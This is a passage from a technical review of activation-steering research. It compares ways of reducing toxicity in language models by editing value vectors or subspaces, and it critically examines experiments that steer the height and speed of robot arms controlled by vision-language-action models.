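| Subtract the main direction of 128 value vectors | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Subtract the probe | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Subtracting just one of the model's 98,304 value vectors lowered toxicity by a third, while DPO lowered it by more than half. Lee and colleagues also had each version of the model continue 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and measured how many words overlapped with the real text. All versions scored about the same as the original model.

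The sample continuations show how a model can become less toxic by changing the subject. Given the prompt "You are such a piece of", the original GPT-2 completed the insult. With one toxic vector subtracted, it produced "work. I've been working on this for a while". The DPO version also continued with "work", followed by praise for the person's work. A toxicity classifier would rate both as non-toxic, although neither makes much sense as a continuation of the prompt.

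### What DPO changes inside the model

Lee and colleagues then compared GPT-2's weights before and after DPO and found that they had barely changed. The toxic value vectors still pointed in almost the same directions, with cosine similarities above 0.99. But their coefficients were lower, because small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream so that it matched the toxic vectors' keys less strongly.

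Most value vectors in those earlier layers had moved in the opposite direction to this shift, because most of GPT-2's coefficients are slightly negative. If a vector's coefficient is −0.1 and training changes the vector by $d$, the layer's output changes by $-0.1d$. Because the toxic vectors remain after training, Lee and colleagues could also make the model toxic again, which may help explain why safety training is fragile.

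Yang and colleagues argue that toxic vectors account for only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In the test described earlier, they gave vectors with toxic top tokens their average coefficients after DPO, but this covered at most 59 vectors per model. They also ran the test on the 256 value vectors in each model that were most similar to a toxicity probe. This reproduced 23.9% of the reduction in GPT-2 and 16.5% in Mistral-7B, but only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

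The rest came from small changes throughout the network. DPO moved 52% to 58% of neurons away from toxicity and the others towards it, so these two large sets of changes partly cancelled out. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful changes into the original models, GPT-2's toxicity score fell from 0.545 to 0.139, compared with 0.210 after DPO. Compared with DPO, this method also left Mistral-7B less toxic, but it left the other two models slightly more toxic.

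This led to a method that needs no information from DPO. It changes the coefficients of 55% of neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduces toxicity according to the probe. (The version described earlier uses word embeddings instead of a probe.) In all four models, the probe version reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did, with lower perplexity. The overlap with real Wikipedia text fell a little in every model, for example from 0.193 to 0.183 in GPT-2.

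A simplified calculation shows how such tiny changes can have a large and fairly specific effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, 55% of the neurons is about 250,000. If each change moves the output by $\varepsilon$ away from toxicity, the total is $250{,}000\varepsilon$. In an unrelated direction, changes of the same size are as likely to be positive as negative, so they mostly cancel. Their typical total is $\sqrt{250{,}000}\,\varepsilon$, or $500\varepsilon$, which is 500 times smaller.

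With ten vectors, the same calculation gives a ratio of about three. The calculation simplifies how real vectors behave, but side effects are still less likely to cancel when the changes are fewer and larger. This may partly explain why fixing ten coefficients at 3 raised GPT-2's perplexity by 17%, while changing more than half of its coefficients by 1% left perplexity about the same.

### Amplifying, suppressing and reversing value vectors

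*GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied more directly how changing the coefficients of toxic and non-toxic vectors affects the 24-layer GPT-2. A follow-up, *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), added Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a newer model with gated layers. Both papers used 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the first ten tokens of each continuation with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier.

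They selected vectors with a probe, as Lee and colleagues had done. They classed the value vectors most similar to the probe as toxic and the least similar as non-toxic. These "non-toxic" vectors are quite different from the ones Geva and colleagues picked by hand. One in Qwen3 has the top tokens "mia", "zym", "ographic" and "adjacent", so nobody looking for polite language would choose it. But when its coefficient is negative, the vector promotes swear words, so a positive coefficient makes those words less likely.

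The first experiment multiplied the positive coefficients of some of these vectors by 10. In both GPT-2 and Qwen3, amplifying toxic vectors quickly made the text more toxic, and amplifying non-toxic vectors made it less toxic. This supports the idea behind the ten-vector experiment, because it shows that strengthening vectors that oppose toxicity also works in a model with gated layers. But it doesn't show that choosing vectors by their words works in Qwen3, and the experiment multiplied the coefficients instead of setting them to fixed values.

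Suppressing toxic vectors reduced toxicity much less. Switching off the 500 most toxic ones lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3. In GPT-2, suppressing more vectors sometimes made toxicity rise again.

The last experiment changed the signs of coefficients so that the feed-forward layers pushed either towards the probe's direction or away from it. Pushing towards it gave toxicity scores close to 1 in GPT-2, and pushing away brought scores close to 0 in both models. Changing so many signs probably damages the text, and a classifier can score broken text as non-toxic. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence than the high ones, since random damage is unlikely to produce text that is almost always toxic.

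### Why toxicity survives without the toxic vectors

Duan and colleagues conclude in the 2026 paper that selecting individual vectors is not enough, because the remaining vectors can still combine to produce toxic text. Suppose, for example, that the residual stream has two dimensions, the toxic direction is $(1, 0)$, and two value vectors are $(0.1, 1)$ and $(0.1, -1)$. Both are almost at right angles to the toxic direction, so neither would appear on a list of toxic vectors. But if both have a coefficient of 1, their sum is $(0.2, 0)$, which points exactly in the toxic direction. Fifty such pairs add as much in that direction as one purely toxic vector of length 1 with a coefficient of 10.

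This is a strong argument against trying to remove toxicity by switching off toxic vectors. It is a weaker argument against upweighting vectors that oppose it. If $t$ is the toxic direction, the amount of toxicity in a layer's output is

$$c = \sum_i m_i\,(v_i \cdot t).$$

Fixing the coefficient of vector $j$ at $\alpha$ changes this amount by $(\alpha - m_j)(v_j \cdot t)$. The change is the same whether the toxicity came from one vector or from thousands, so upweighting non-toxic vectors doesn't require finding the toxic ones.

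Upweighting has a weakness in that its push doesn't adapt to the text. Suppose it lowers $c$ by about 5 on every input. A mildly toxic output falls from 5 to 0, but a very toxic one only falls from 20 to 15. A harmless output goes from 0 to −5, which changes the text unnecessarily. Ideally, an intervention would remove whatever toxicity is present and change nothing else.

### Removing a toxic subspace

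ProFS (Uppaal et al., 2025) tries to do this by editing the value vectors themselves. It assumes that toxicity occupies a few directions in each layer, which form a toxic subspace. To find them, it runs pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model, takes the differences between the feed-forward outputs, and extracts the main directions in those differences.

If $d_1, \dots, d_r$ are these directions, each with length 1 and at right angles to the others, the edited value vectors are

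$$v_i' = v_i - \sum_{j=1}^{r} (d_j \cdot v_i)\,d_j.$$

None of the edited vectors has a component in the toxic subspace, so no linear combination of them can have one either. This prevents vectors that are harmless individually from being toxic together. Attention and any unedited layers can still add toxic content to the residual stream.

Duan and colleagues found that ProFS often picks the wrong directions because not every layer represents toxicity clearly. In Qwen3, the main direction in layer 22 promotes swear words, but the one in layer 27 promotes "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic". Removing the layer 27 direction would damage the model without making it less toxic.

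Their own method, GloSS, collects directions from all layers and keeps only the clearly toxic ones:

1. Extract several candidate directions from each layer, in the same way as ProFS.
2. Find each candidate's top tokens, and calculate what share of them are on a list of offensive words.
3. Keep the candidates whose share is well above average, and reduce them to a few main directions.
4. Remove these directions from the value vectors in many layers.

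The second step uses the same vocabulary projection as hand selection, but a program checks the words instead of a person. Without this step, the edited Qwen3-8B had a toxicity score of 0.298 instead of 0.253 and a perplexity of 15.24 instead of 11.38.

The case for a single subspace shared by all layers is mixed. In one test, Duan and colleagues took the average residual stream in an early or late layer, added 100 times a toxic direction $d$ from a middle layer, and found that the top tokens became swear words. But multiplying by the output embedding matrix $E$ gives

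$$E(x + 100d) = Ex + 100\,Ed,$$

so a large enough multiple of $d$ will always bring the top tokens of $d$ to the top. This would happen even if the layer never used that direction. It is more convincing that toxic directions extracted separately from different layers are sometimes nearly identical, such as those from layers 20 and 21 in Qwen3, although neighbouring layers are the likeliest to agree.

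### How well GloSS works

In 2025, Duan and colleagues tested GloSS on GPT-2 and three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. The toxic subspace had only 4 of 1,024 dimensions in GPT-2 and 45 of 4,096 in Mistral-7B. In all four models, GloSS reduced toxicity more than ProFS, DPO and ordinary fine-tuning on safe text.

The DPO baseline was rather weak, though. Duan and colleagues trained it on 2,000 pairs, and it lowered GPT-2's toxicity by 24%. In the two earlier studies, which created over 24,000 pairs, DPO lowered toxicity in the same model by 54% and 61%. GloSS lowered it by 57%, so its lead over DPO may be mostly due to the smaller training set Duan and colleagues used.

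The method is also sensitive to the choice of layers. In Mistral-7B, editing every layer from the third onwards gave a perplexity of 9.7. Starting one layer earlier raised it to 231.7, which means the model had essentially stopped working.

The 2026 paper tested newer models, including three sizes of Qwen3, and added a second set of about 1,500 English prompts from PolyglotoxicityPrompts. It also compared GloSS with two methods that leave the weights alone. One adds a safety reminder to the prompt. In the other, called self-examination, the model checks its own output, tries again up to three times if the text seems toxic, and then refuses to answer. These are the main results for Qwen3-14B-Base:

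| Method | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, PolyglotoxicityPrompts | Perplexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.469 | 0.552 | 9.67 | 0.486 |
| Safety reminder | 0.423 | 0.486 | 9.64 | 0.483 |
| Self-examination | 0.242 | 0.225 | 9.66 | 0.496 |
| Fine-tuning on safe text | 0.416 | 0.527 | 9.53 | 0.442 |
| DPO | 0.292 | 0.372 | 9.92 | 0.432 |
| ProFS | 0.227 | 0.273 | 10.75 | 0.362 |
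| GloSS | 0.214 | 0.242 | 10.14 | 0.378 |

Consistency measures how similar the model's words are to those in a Wikipedia text on the same subject, so it partly tests whether steering changes the topic. GloSS lowered consistency by 22% in this model, though perplexity rose by only 5%. The drop was much smaller in Qwen3-8B, from 0.436 to 0.417. A small rise in perplexity is therefore poor evidence that a model stays on topic, and perplexity was the only measure of damage in the ten-vector experiment.

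Self-examination is a serious competitor to GloSS. It produced less toxic text on one of the two prompt sets for Qwen3-14B and did almost no damage by these measures. But it takes extra computation and sometimes gives no answer, which makes its toxicity scores look better than they would if it always answered.

Duan and colleagues also ran the kind of control that the ten-vector experiment lacked, removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions as the toxic one from four models. Toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts stayed within 0.015 of the unedited model's, while perplexity rose even more than with GloSS. A general disturbance to the model therefore cannot explain why GloSS reduces toxicity.

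However, GloSS needs examples. It lowered the toxicity score of Qwen3-8B from 0.452 to 0.253 with 500 pairs of sentences, but only to 0.428 with 50 pairs. Someone without suitable examples could still select value vectors by searching for words like "safe".

### Comparing the ten vectors with later methods

None of these later studies tested the ten hand-picked vectors again, but all of them included the 24-layer GPT-2. This makes a rough comparison possible, using the relative changes in toxicity and perplexity:

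| Method | Source | Fall in toxicity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix ten hand-picked coefficients at 3 | Geva and colleagues | 47% | 17% |
| Subtract one toxic value vector | Lee and colleagues | 33% | 7% |
| DPO | Lee and colleagues | 54% | 8% |
| Change 55% of coefficients by 1% | Yang and colleagues | 63% | about 0% |
| ProFS | Duan and colleagues | 44% | 9% |
| GloSS | Duan and colleagues | 57% | 9% |

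The toxicity figures are not strictly comparable because the first row counts texts above a threshold, the others use toxicity scores, and the studies used different classifiers and text lengths. The researchers also calculated perplexity differently, since the unedited GPT-2 scored about 21.7 in the first three studies and 29.7 in the last.

The ten vectors reduced toxicity fairly well for a method that required no training or labelled examples, but they raised perplexity about twice as much as most later methods did. Nobody has shown whether a lower strength or a better choice of ten vectors would eliminate that difference.

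## Changing a robot's speed and height

Robots are a harder test than the toxicity experiments, because a vector chosen for the word "slow" has to change a movement rather than the words a model outputs. Häon and colleagues tried this with two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA (7 billion parameters) in a simulator and π0-FAST (3 billion) on a physical arm.

Steering can affect OpenVLA's movements only through its action tokens, which Hochedel and Lalonde (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. Each action has seven components, covering position, orientation and the gripper. The model's developers divided the range of each component into 256 bins and reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary to represent them. If the model always picks the most likely token, steering changes a movement only when it makes a different bin's token the most likely.

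A value vector can promote action tokens directly. In both robot models, Häon and colleagues found that action tokens made up at least a few percent of the value vectors' top 100 tokens in every layer, and that their share was largest in the last layer.

### "Fast" and "slow" vectors in simulation

In simulation, Häon and colleagues tested OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten multi-stage tasks such as putting two moka pots on a stove. The model had already been fine-tuned on these tasks. They hand-picked groups of 10 or 20 "fast" or "slow" vectors and fixed the vectors' coefficients at one of six values from 2 to 20. They ran each task ten times per setting and measured how far the end-effector, the tool at the end of the arm, moved at each step.

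The "fast" vectors produced 27.73% more displacement than the "slow" ones on average, and 148.54% more in the most extreme case. These figures compare two interventions with each other, so they don't show what either one did to the unsteered model. If the unsteered arm moves 10 mm per step, any of these results would give a difference of about 28%:

| "Fast" vectors (invented data) | "Slow" vectors (invented data) | What happened |
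|---|---|---|
| 12.8 mm | 10 mm | Only the "fast" vectors had an effect |
| 10 mm | 7.8 mm | Only the "slow" vectors had an effect |
| 8 mm | 6.3 mm | Both slowed the arm |

The simulator tests also had no random-vector control or prompting baseline. Random vectors might have changed the displacement just as much.

Häon and colleagues report that all ten of their matched comparisons were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Each comparison may correspond to one of the ten tasks, since two group sizes and six strengths would give 12 comparisons. The effect sizes ($d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) range from −0.091, which is close to zero, to 1.419, which is large. If positive values mean that the "fast" vectors moved the arm further, then the "slow" vectors moved it further in at least one comparison, which doesn't fit the claim that "fast" vectors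 consistently produced larger movements.

It is also odd for such a small effect to be so clearly significant. In a paired t-test on $n$ pairs, with $d$ calculated from the differences within pairs, the test statistic is

$$t = d\sqrt{n}.$$

With 100 pairs, an effect of −0.091 gives $t = -0.91$ and a p-value of about 0.36. A p-value below 0.001 would take about 1,300 pairs. One possible explanation is that the test counted each time step as a separate observation, which would make the evidence look much stronger than it is because consecutive steps of the same run are very similar. Another is that $d$ uses the spread between runs instead of the spread of the paired differences, in which case a consistent but tiny difference could be significant.

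### Slow movement or a stuck robot

Tcheng and Zhu (2026), who retested the method in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, point out that Häon and colleagues do not report whether the robot completed its tasks. This makes the displacement figures hard to interpret, because a robot that gets stuck also moves less.

Getting stuck is common even without steering. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran an unsteered OpenVLA on the same ten tasks, also called LIBERO-10. It succeeded in 51.6% of 500 runs, with success rates ranging from 12% for the two moka pots to 80% for putting a book in a desk caddy. Failed runs continued to the 520-step limit, and in some the gripper stayed almost still next to the object.

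Suppose a successful run averages 10 mm per step, and a failed run averages 5 mm because the arm is stuck half the time. If half of all runs fail, the average is 7.5 mm. If "slow" vectors make 80% of runs fail, the average falls to 6 mm. A group of "fast" vectors that had no effect would then average 25% more displacement per step than the "slow" group, although neither group changed how fast the arm moves when it isn't stuck.

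This would be easier to check with reported success rates, or with speed measured only while the arm carries an object. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a follow-up that adjusts the steering strength during a run, includes task completion in the quantity it optimises.

### Early and late layers

A second simulator experiment tested whether the vectors' location in OpenVLA matters. Häon and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour method to find groups of "up" vectors in the first half of the network, in the second half, and in the whole network. They tested three group sizes and six strengths for each location, for a total of 54 settings. These and the 24 settings for "fast" and "slow" make up the 78 "ablations" mentioned on their project page.

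The average displacement was 0.098 for vectors from the whole network, 0.086 for late vectors and 0.007 for early ones. The effect size was −0.376 for early versus late vectors, −0.321 for early versus whole-network vectors and −0.062 for late versus whole-network vectors. Dividing the differences between the averages by these effect sizes gives standard deviations of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, two to three times the largest average. Steering with "up" vectors was therefore far from a reliable way to move the arm in one direction.

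On the project page, Häon and colleagues write that groups with neurons from all layers "consistently produce stronger motion effects". An effect size of −0.062 doesn't support this. The two conditions were also very similar to begin with. Nine of the ten "up" vectors that the paper lists for the smallest whole-network group are in the second half of the network. The tenth is just before the halfway point, and its second-highest token is an action token, so it may act on movement more directly than the word "up" suggests.

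It is clearer that early vectors had weak effects, which fits the low output scores that Arad and colleagues found for early features in language models. But the clustering ran separately on each half of the network, so depth was not the only difference. The early half may have had worse "up" vectors.

The depth experiment also may not have measured vertical movement. Häon and colleagues call the quantity "Y-displacement", which sounds vertical, but Tcheng and Zhu, who use another set of LIBERO tasks, treat $x$ and $y$ as horizontal and $z$ as height. If the $Y$ in the depth experiment is the simulator's own axis, the figures describe sideways movement and are little evidence of whether "up" vectors raise the arm.

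### Tests on a physical arm

The physical robot was a UR5 industrial arm with one camera on its wrist and another overlooking the workspace. π0-FAST's training data did not include this setup, and the model could not do the tasks without further training. Häon and colleagues therefore recorded demonstrations with a joystick and used LoRA to fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each task.

The demonstrations were deliberately varied in height or speed, but the written instructions never mentioned these differences. The model thus learned several ways of doing each task without learning words for them. The experiment tested whether upweighting "low" or "slow" vectors would make the robot do the task in the matching way.

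| | Height test | Speed test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Put a toy penguin in a basket | Put a toy seal on a plate |
| Demonstrations | 75: 25 each at low, medium and high height | 120: 20 for each combination of three speeds and two plates |
| Original instruction | "place penguin in basket" | "place seal on blue plate" |
| Prompting baseline | "low place penguin in basket", or the same with "high" | "slow safe place seal on blue plate", or the same with "fast risk" |
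| Measurement | Greatest height of the end-effector | Average displacement between successive actions |
| Actions the robot executed | Those of the condition being tested | Always those of the unsteered model |

For each intervention, Häon and colleagues fixed six vectors at a strength of 10. They compared the results with those from no intervention, from the changed prompts, and from six random vectors at the same strength. They ran each condition ten times.

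The "low" vectors gave the lowest trajectories of any condition, and the "slow" vectors gave the smallest displacements. The "high", "fast" and random vectors gave results similar to the unsteered model's. Adding words to the prompt had a weaker effect than steering. Häon and colleagues present these results as box plots, without a significance test.

On the project page, Häon and colleagues write that the robot works in a higher space when they activate the "high" vectors and faster when they activate the "fast" ones. The measurements in the paper don't support either claim.

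### Predicted speed and actual speed

In the speed test, all versions of the model received the same camera images and joint positions at every step, and each predicted an action. The robot executed only the unsteered prediction. This makes the comparison of predictions precise, because any difference must come from the steering or the prompt.

However, it doesn't show that steering makes the robot slower. If the arm had followed the "slow" predictions, it would have been in a different place at the next step, and the model would have received different images. The arm might have continued slowly to the plate, stopped halfway, or missed the seal. The paper's plot of cumulative displacement, where the "slow" line falls steadily behind, also adds up predicted movements that the robot never made.

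Predicted actions can be a poor guide to what an arm will do. Hochedel and Lalonde fine-tuned OpenVLA models for a UR5e, a newer version of the same arm, and found that promising results on recorded data did not lead to stable behaviour on the robot. They attribute much of the gap to problems such as inconsistent coordinate frames, timing and image processing, so their results don't imply that "slow" steering would fail.

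The height test doesn't have this problem, because the robot executed the steered actions. The "low" result is therefore the paper's best evidence that upweighting can change how a robot actually moves. The missing success rates still matter, since a robot that fails to lift the penguin properly could also have a low maximum height.

### How strong the baselines were

Häon and colleagues used the same set of six random vectors throughout the evaluation. Ten runs with this set show how much its effect varies between runs, but not how much the effect varies between random sets. Under the earlier formula for random controls, beating a single random set gives only $p = 0.5$.

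The random vectors probably also disturbed the model less, because they are less likely than a themed group to point in similar directions. The "high" vectors are a better control for this, although Häon and colleagues didn't intend them as one. They share a theme and had the same strength, but they barely changed the arm's height. This makes it less likely that a general disturbance explains the "low" result than the random control alone would suggest.

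The prompting baseline was weak. Häon and colleagues tried only one wording for each condition. "Low place penguin in basket" is ungrammatical and unclear even to a person, and "Fast risk place seal on blue plate" is worse. They could have tried a more natural wording, such as "carry the penguin close to the table".

The fine-tuning also put prompting at a disadvantage. All 75 penguin demonstrations used the same instruction regardless of height, so the model couldn't learn from them how wording relates to movement. The experiment shows that steering can do more than one awkward prompt on a model trained this way, but not how it would compare with a well-written prompt on a model that had learned to follow such instructions.

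The tests also lacked a fine-tuning baseline, since every condition used the same fine-tuned model. A comparison would have been easy because Häon and colleagues knew which demonstrations were low, medium and high. They could have trained another copy of the model with the height in the instruction, or on the 25 low demonstrations alone. Either would probably compete well with steering when someone knows in advance which behaviour they want. Steering would still be useful for requests that nobody anticipated when collecting the data, but these tests covered only behaviours already in the demonstrations.

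### Why only "low" and "slow" worked

Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal trajectory as high and fast, which would leave the "high" and "fast" vectors with little to add. This is plausible because a model trained on demonstrations split evenly between three heights and three speeds won't necessarily settle on the middle. Comparing the unsteered runs with the three groups of demonstrations would test the idea. If the unsteered arm carried the penguin about as high as in the "high" demonstrations, the explanation would be convincing. If it carried the penguin at medium height, the "high" vectors would have had room to raise it, and their failure would need another explanation.

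The quality of the word lists doesn't explain why the "low" vectors had the larger effect, because their lists were more mixed. Two of the six "low" vectors also promote "high", while only one of the six "high" vectors promotes "low".

Another possibility is that the groups differ in depth. π0-FAST has 16,384 value vectors in each of its 18 layers. On the earlier assumption that the numbering runs from the first layer to the last, the groups are in these layers:

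| Group | Layers of the six vectors | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1, 15, 16, 16, 16, 17 | Lower movement |
| High | 16, 17, 17, 17, 17, 17 | Similar to the unsteered model |
| Slow | 5, 7, 15, 15, 15, 15 | Smaller predicted movements |
| Fast | 15, 15, 16, 16, 17, 17 | Similar to the unsteered model |

Both groups that worked include at least one vector from the first half of the network, and the other two include none. A change in layer 5 passes through 13 more layers, which can turn it into a change in movement, whereas a change in layer 17 passes through only one more and has to act almost directly on the scores of action tokens. With only four groups, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, and it doesn't fit well with the depth experiment, where early vectors did very little in OpenVLA. A simple check would be to repeat the height test without the "low" vector in layer 1.

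The "slow" group may also affect movement more directly. One of its vectors has four action tokens among its top ten tokens, alongside "slow" and "slowly". Upweighting this vector promotes those four tokens at every step, which could shrink the predicted movements even if the concept of slowness played no part. One "fast" vector has two action tokens in its top ten, and the "low" and "high" vectors have none.

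The tests may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect of the "high" vectors. With ten runs per condition, an ordinary t-test reaches $p = 0.05$ only if the two averages differ by about 0.94 standard deviations. If the "high" vectors raised the arm by half a standard deviation, the test would usually find no significant difference from the baseline. The speed test is less limited by sample size because its identical inputs make small differences easier to see.

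### Limitations that Häon and colleagues acknowledge

Besides the problem of choosing vectors by their words instead of their effects, Häon and colleagues warn that a vector's meaning can change across models, tasks and time, so an "up" vector that works in one setting may do something else in another. They also don't know how fine-tuning affects steering. Some concepts survive robot training, but further training could make them harder to reach or weaken their connection with movement. The small datasets used for the UR5 may have made the model less steerable.

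They ran physical tests on two tasks in which a single arm picks up a toy and puts it down. They suggest testing robots that move around or have two arms, and testing in environments less controlled than a laboratory table.

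## Repeating the robot tests with task success measured

Tcheng and Zhu tested in simulation whether upweighting "up" vectors makes a robot arm carry objects higher. They also reported how often the arm finished its task, which Häon and colleagues had not done for their steered robots. On Tcheng and Zhu's two main tasks the arm carried objects slightly lower, and across all ten tasks its success rate fell from 97% to 68%.

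### Measuring carry height

Tcheng and Zhu used OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model developed from OpenVLA. Their version also outputs action tokens. Its developers had trained it on all 130 tasks in the LIBERO simulator, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Tcheng and Zhu tested it on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks with the same objects and layout but different instructions, such as "put the bowl on the plate". They ran each method from 50 starting states per task.

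Häon and colleagues had measured the greatest height the arm reached, which may come at a moment when it isn't carrying anything. Tcheng and Zhu averaged the height over the steps in which the robot was carrying an object:

$$h = \frac{\sum_t d_t z_t}{\sum_t d_t}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the height of the end-effector at step $t$, and $d_t$ is the horizontal distance it moves in that step. Because of this weighting, a robot cannot raise its average by holding the object still in the air. They then turned the average into a score for each task $k$:

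$$\text{score} = \frac{h - h_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The number $h_k$ is the median for successful unsteered runs, and $\sigma_k$ is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of those runs. This gap was about 22 mm for putting the bowl on the cabinet or the plate and about 28 mm for putting it on the stove, so a score of 1 means carrying the bowl that much higher than usual.

### Upweighting, prompting and training compared

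Tcheng and Zhu selected 20 "up" vectors by keyword and upweighted them by fixing their coefficients at 10 or 20 for the whole run. Their prompting baseline added the word "high" to the start of the instruction.

They also trained small adapters with a method called TinyLoRA, which learns even fewer numbers than ordinary LoRA. For each weight matrix $W$, it takes the two strongest directions from the matrix's singular value decomposition, $W \approx U \Sigma V^\top$, and learns a correction of the form

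$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

The $P_i$ are fixed random 2 × 2 matrices, and training changes only the numbers $v_i$. Each of the model's 32 layers has eight of these numbers, for a total of 256 parameters. The adapter edits the feed-forward weights, so it acts in the same part of the model as upweighting.

Two procedures, evolutionary search and reinforcement learning, trained these adapters on the cabinet and plate tasks. Evolutionary search tries many slightly different sets of parameters and moves towards those with the best overall scores. Reinforcement learning also uses which actions occurred in the better runs. Both rewarded a higher carry and penalised success rates below 90%. For the 256-parameter adapters, evolutionary search took about 61,000 simulated runs and reinforcement learning took 12,800, whereas upweighting took none.

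The other eight tasks, including the stove task, were held out from training:

| Method | Score, cabinet and plate | Success, cabinet and plate | Score, stove | Success, stove | Success, all eight held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Prompt with "high" | +0.09 | 1.00 | +0.04 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| "Up" vectors at 10 | −0.31 | 0.88 | +0.12 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
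| "Up" vectors at 20 | no score | 0.00 | −0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 256-parameter adapter, evolutionary search | +5.78 | 0.92 | +2.68 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 256-parameter adapter, reinforcement learning | +2.93 | 0.93 | +1.96 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

At strength 10, the "up" vectors lowered the bowl by about 7 mm on the cabinet and plate tasks, which is unlikely to be chance. In a normal distribution, the 5th and 95th percentiles are about 3.3 standard deviations apart, which would put the score of −0.31 roughly seven standard errors below the unsteered score. The prompt's +0.09 and the vectors' +0.12 on the stove task are only about two standard errors above the unsteered score, and both amount to 2 or 3 mm.

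Task success also fell very unevenly across tasks. At strength 10, it barely fell on the stove task, so the other seven held-out tasks must have averaged about 0.58. At strength 20, the robot completed the stove task in 8 of 50 runs. The success rate over all 400 held-out runs was 0.02, or about 8 successes, so nearly all of them came from the stove task. Testing strength 10 on that task alone would have shown a small rise in height with almost no drop in success.

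### Comparing the methods at equal held-out success

The adapters changed height much more than the vectors did, but at full strength they also reduced task success more than the vectors at strength 10. The adapter from evolutionary search raised the bowl by 120 mm on the cabinet task and 135 mm on the plate task, but the robot completed only 24% of held-out runs with it.

However, Tcheng and Zhu could reduce this damage without retraining. They multiplied the learned numbers by a factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks the whole correction, and measured height and success at several points along the way. This gives a trade-off curve for each adapter, from which they read the score at a chosen success rate:

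| Adapter | Score at 0.90 held-out success | Score at 0.75 held-out success |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search, 8 parameters | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Evolutionary search, 128 parameters | +0.61 | +1.37 |
| Evolutionary search, 256 parameters | +0.45 | +1.33 |
| Reinforcement learning, 128 parameters | +1.16 | +1.78 |
| Reinforcement learning, 256 parameters | +1.65 | +2.33 |
| Reinforcement learning, 384 parameters | +1.26 | +1.97 |

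These scores are for the cabinet and plate tasks. At 256 parameters, evolutionary search has the larger effect at full strength, but reinforcement learning has more than three times the effect when both keep held-out success at 0.90. At that success level, the robot trained with reinforcement learning still carries the bowl about 36 mm higher than usual. Each adapter comes from a single training run, so another run could change the ranking of adapters with similar scores.

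Upweighting has no entry in this table because Tcheng and Zhu tested only two strengths, and both left held-out success below 0.75. With the vectors at 10, upweighting had a success rate of 0.63 and a score of −0.31. Interpolating roughly between the figures for the 256-parameter reinforcement-learning adapter gives a score of about +2.7 at the same success rate. A lower strength would probably do less damage to task success, but the effect would also have to change direction for upweighting to match the adapter.

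The prompt is better than upweighting here only because it does no harm. Adding one word is also a minimal prompting baseline, and the model's training instructions may never have described how high to carry something.

### How far this tests the original claim

The settings are close to those of the original simulator experiments, in which Häon and colleagues also tried groups of 20 vectors at strengths of 10 and 20 on a model from the OpenVLA family. If strength 20 made their robot fail as often as it did here, their displacement averages include many runs in which the arm was stuck or moving uselessly.

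The model is different, though. OpenVLA-OFT had extra training by reinforcement learning, which could have weakened any link between the word "up" and upward movement. It also outputs eight actions at a time, so an error caused by steering lasts eight steps before the model receives a new image. The LIBERO-Goal tasks are shorter than the multi-stage tasks in the original experiments, which should make them easier to complete.

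The choice of concept is a bigger difference. On the physical arm, the "low" and "slow" vectors had an effect, but the "high" and "fast" ones did not. Tcheng and Zhu tested only whether vectors could raise the arm, so their result agrees with the original result for "high" and does not test the one for "low". "Up" also describes a direction of movement, whereas the score measures height during a carry. Vectors that constantly push the gripper upwards could make it miss the bowl, causing failures without making the successful carries any higher.

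Tcheng and Zhu didn't include random vectors either. This barely affects the conclusion that the method failed to raise the bowl, but it leaves the cause of the failures unclear.

### Adjusting the strength during a run

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, attribute the failures to holding the steering strength constant. A robot needs different heights and speeds at different stages of a task. In one of their examples, a robot arm putting a mug in a microwave under constant steering for height lifts the mug too far and hits the top of the microwave. Reducing the strength as the mug goes in would avoid this.

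They also argue that speed is harder to steer than height. The model outputs each action based on the current observation, but speed depends on how the arm's position changes over time, so a vector associated with speed may not control it.

Their method, CTRL-STEER, measures the height or speed at each step and adjusts the coefficients in response. The simpler version uses a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that combines the current error, the accumulated past error and the change in error. If $c^*$ is the target and $c_t$ is the measured value, the error is $e_t = c^* - c_t$, and every chosen vector gets the coefficient

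$$\alpha_t = 4e_t + 0.5\,S_t + 1\,(e_t - e_{t-1}),$$

where $S_t$ is the sum of all the errors so far. Babu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4, 0.5 and 1, and kept the result between 0 and 20. The target was twice the arm's starting height, or a speed of 30 cm/s.

Suppose the arm has been moving at a steady 14 cm/s, which is an error of 0.16 m/s. The first term is 4 × 0.16 = 0.64. If the sum covers 20 steps, the length that Babu and colleagues give for the control horizon, the second term is 0.5 × 20 × 0.16 = 1.6. The third term is zero because the error isn't changing, so the coefficient is about 2.2. With the error in centimetres per second, the first term alone would be 64, and the coefficient would stay at its limit of 20.

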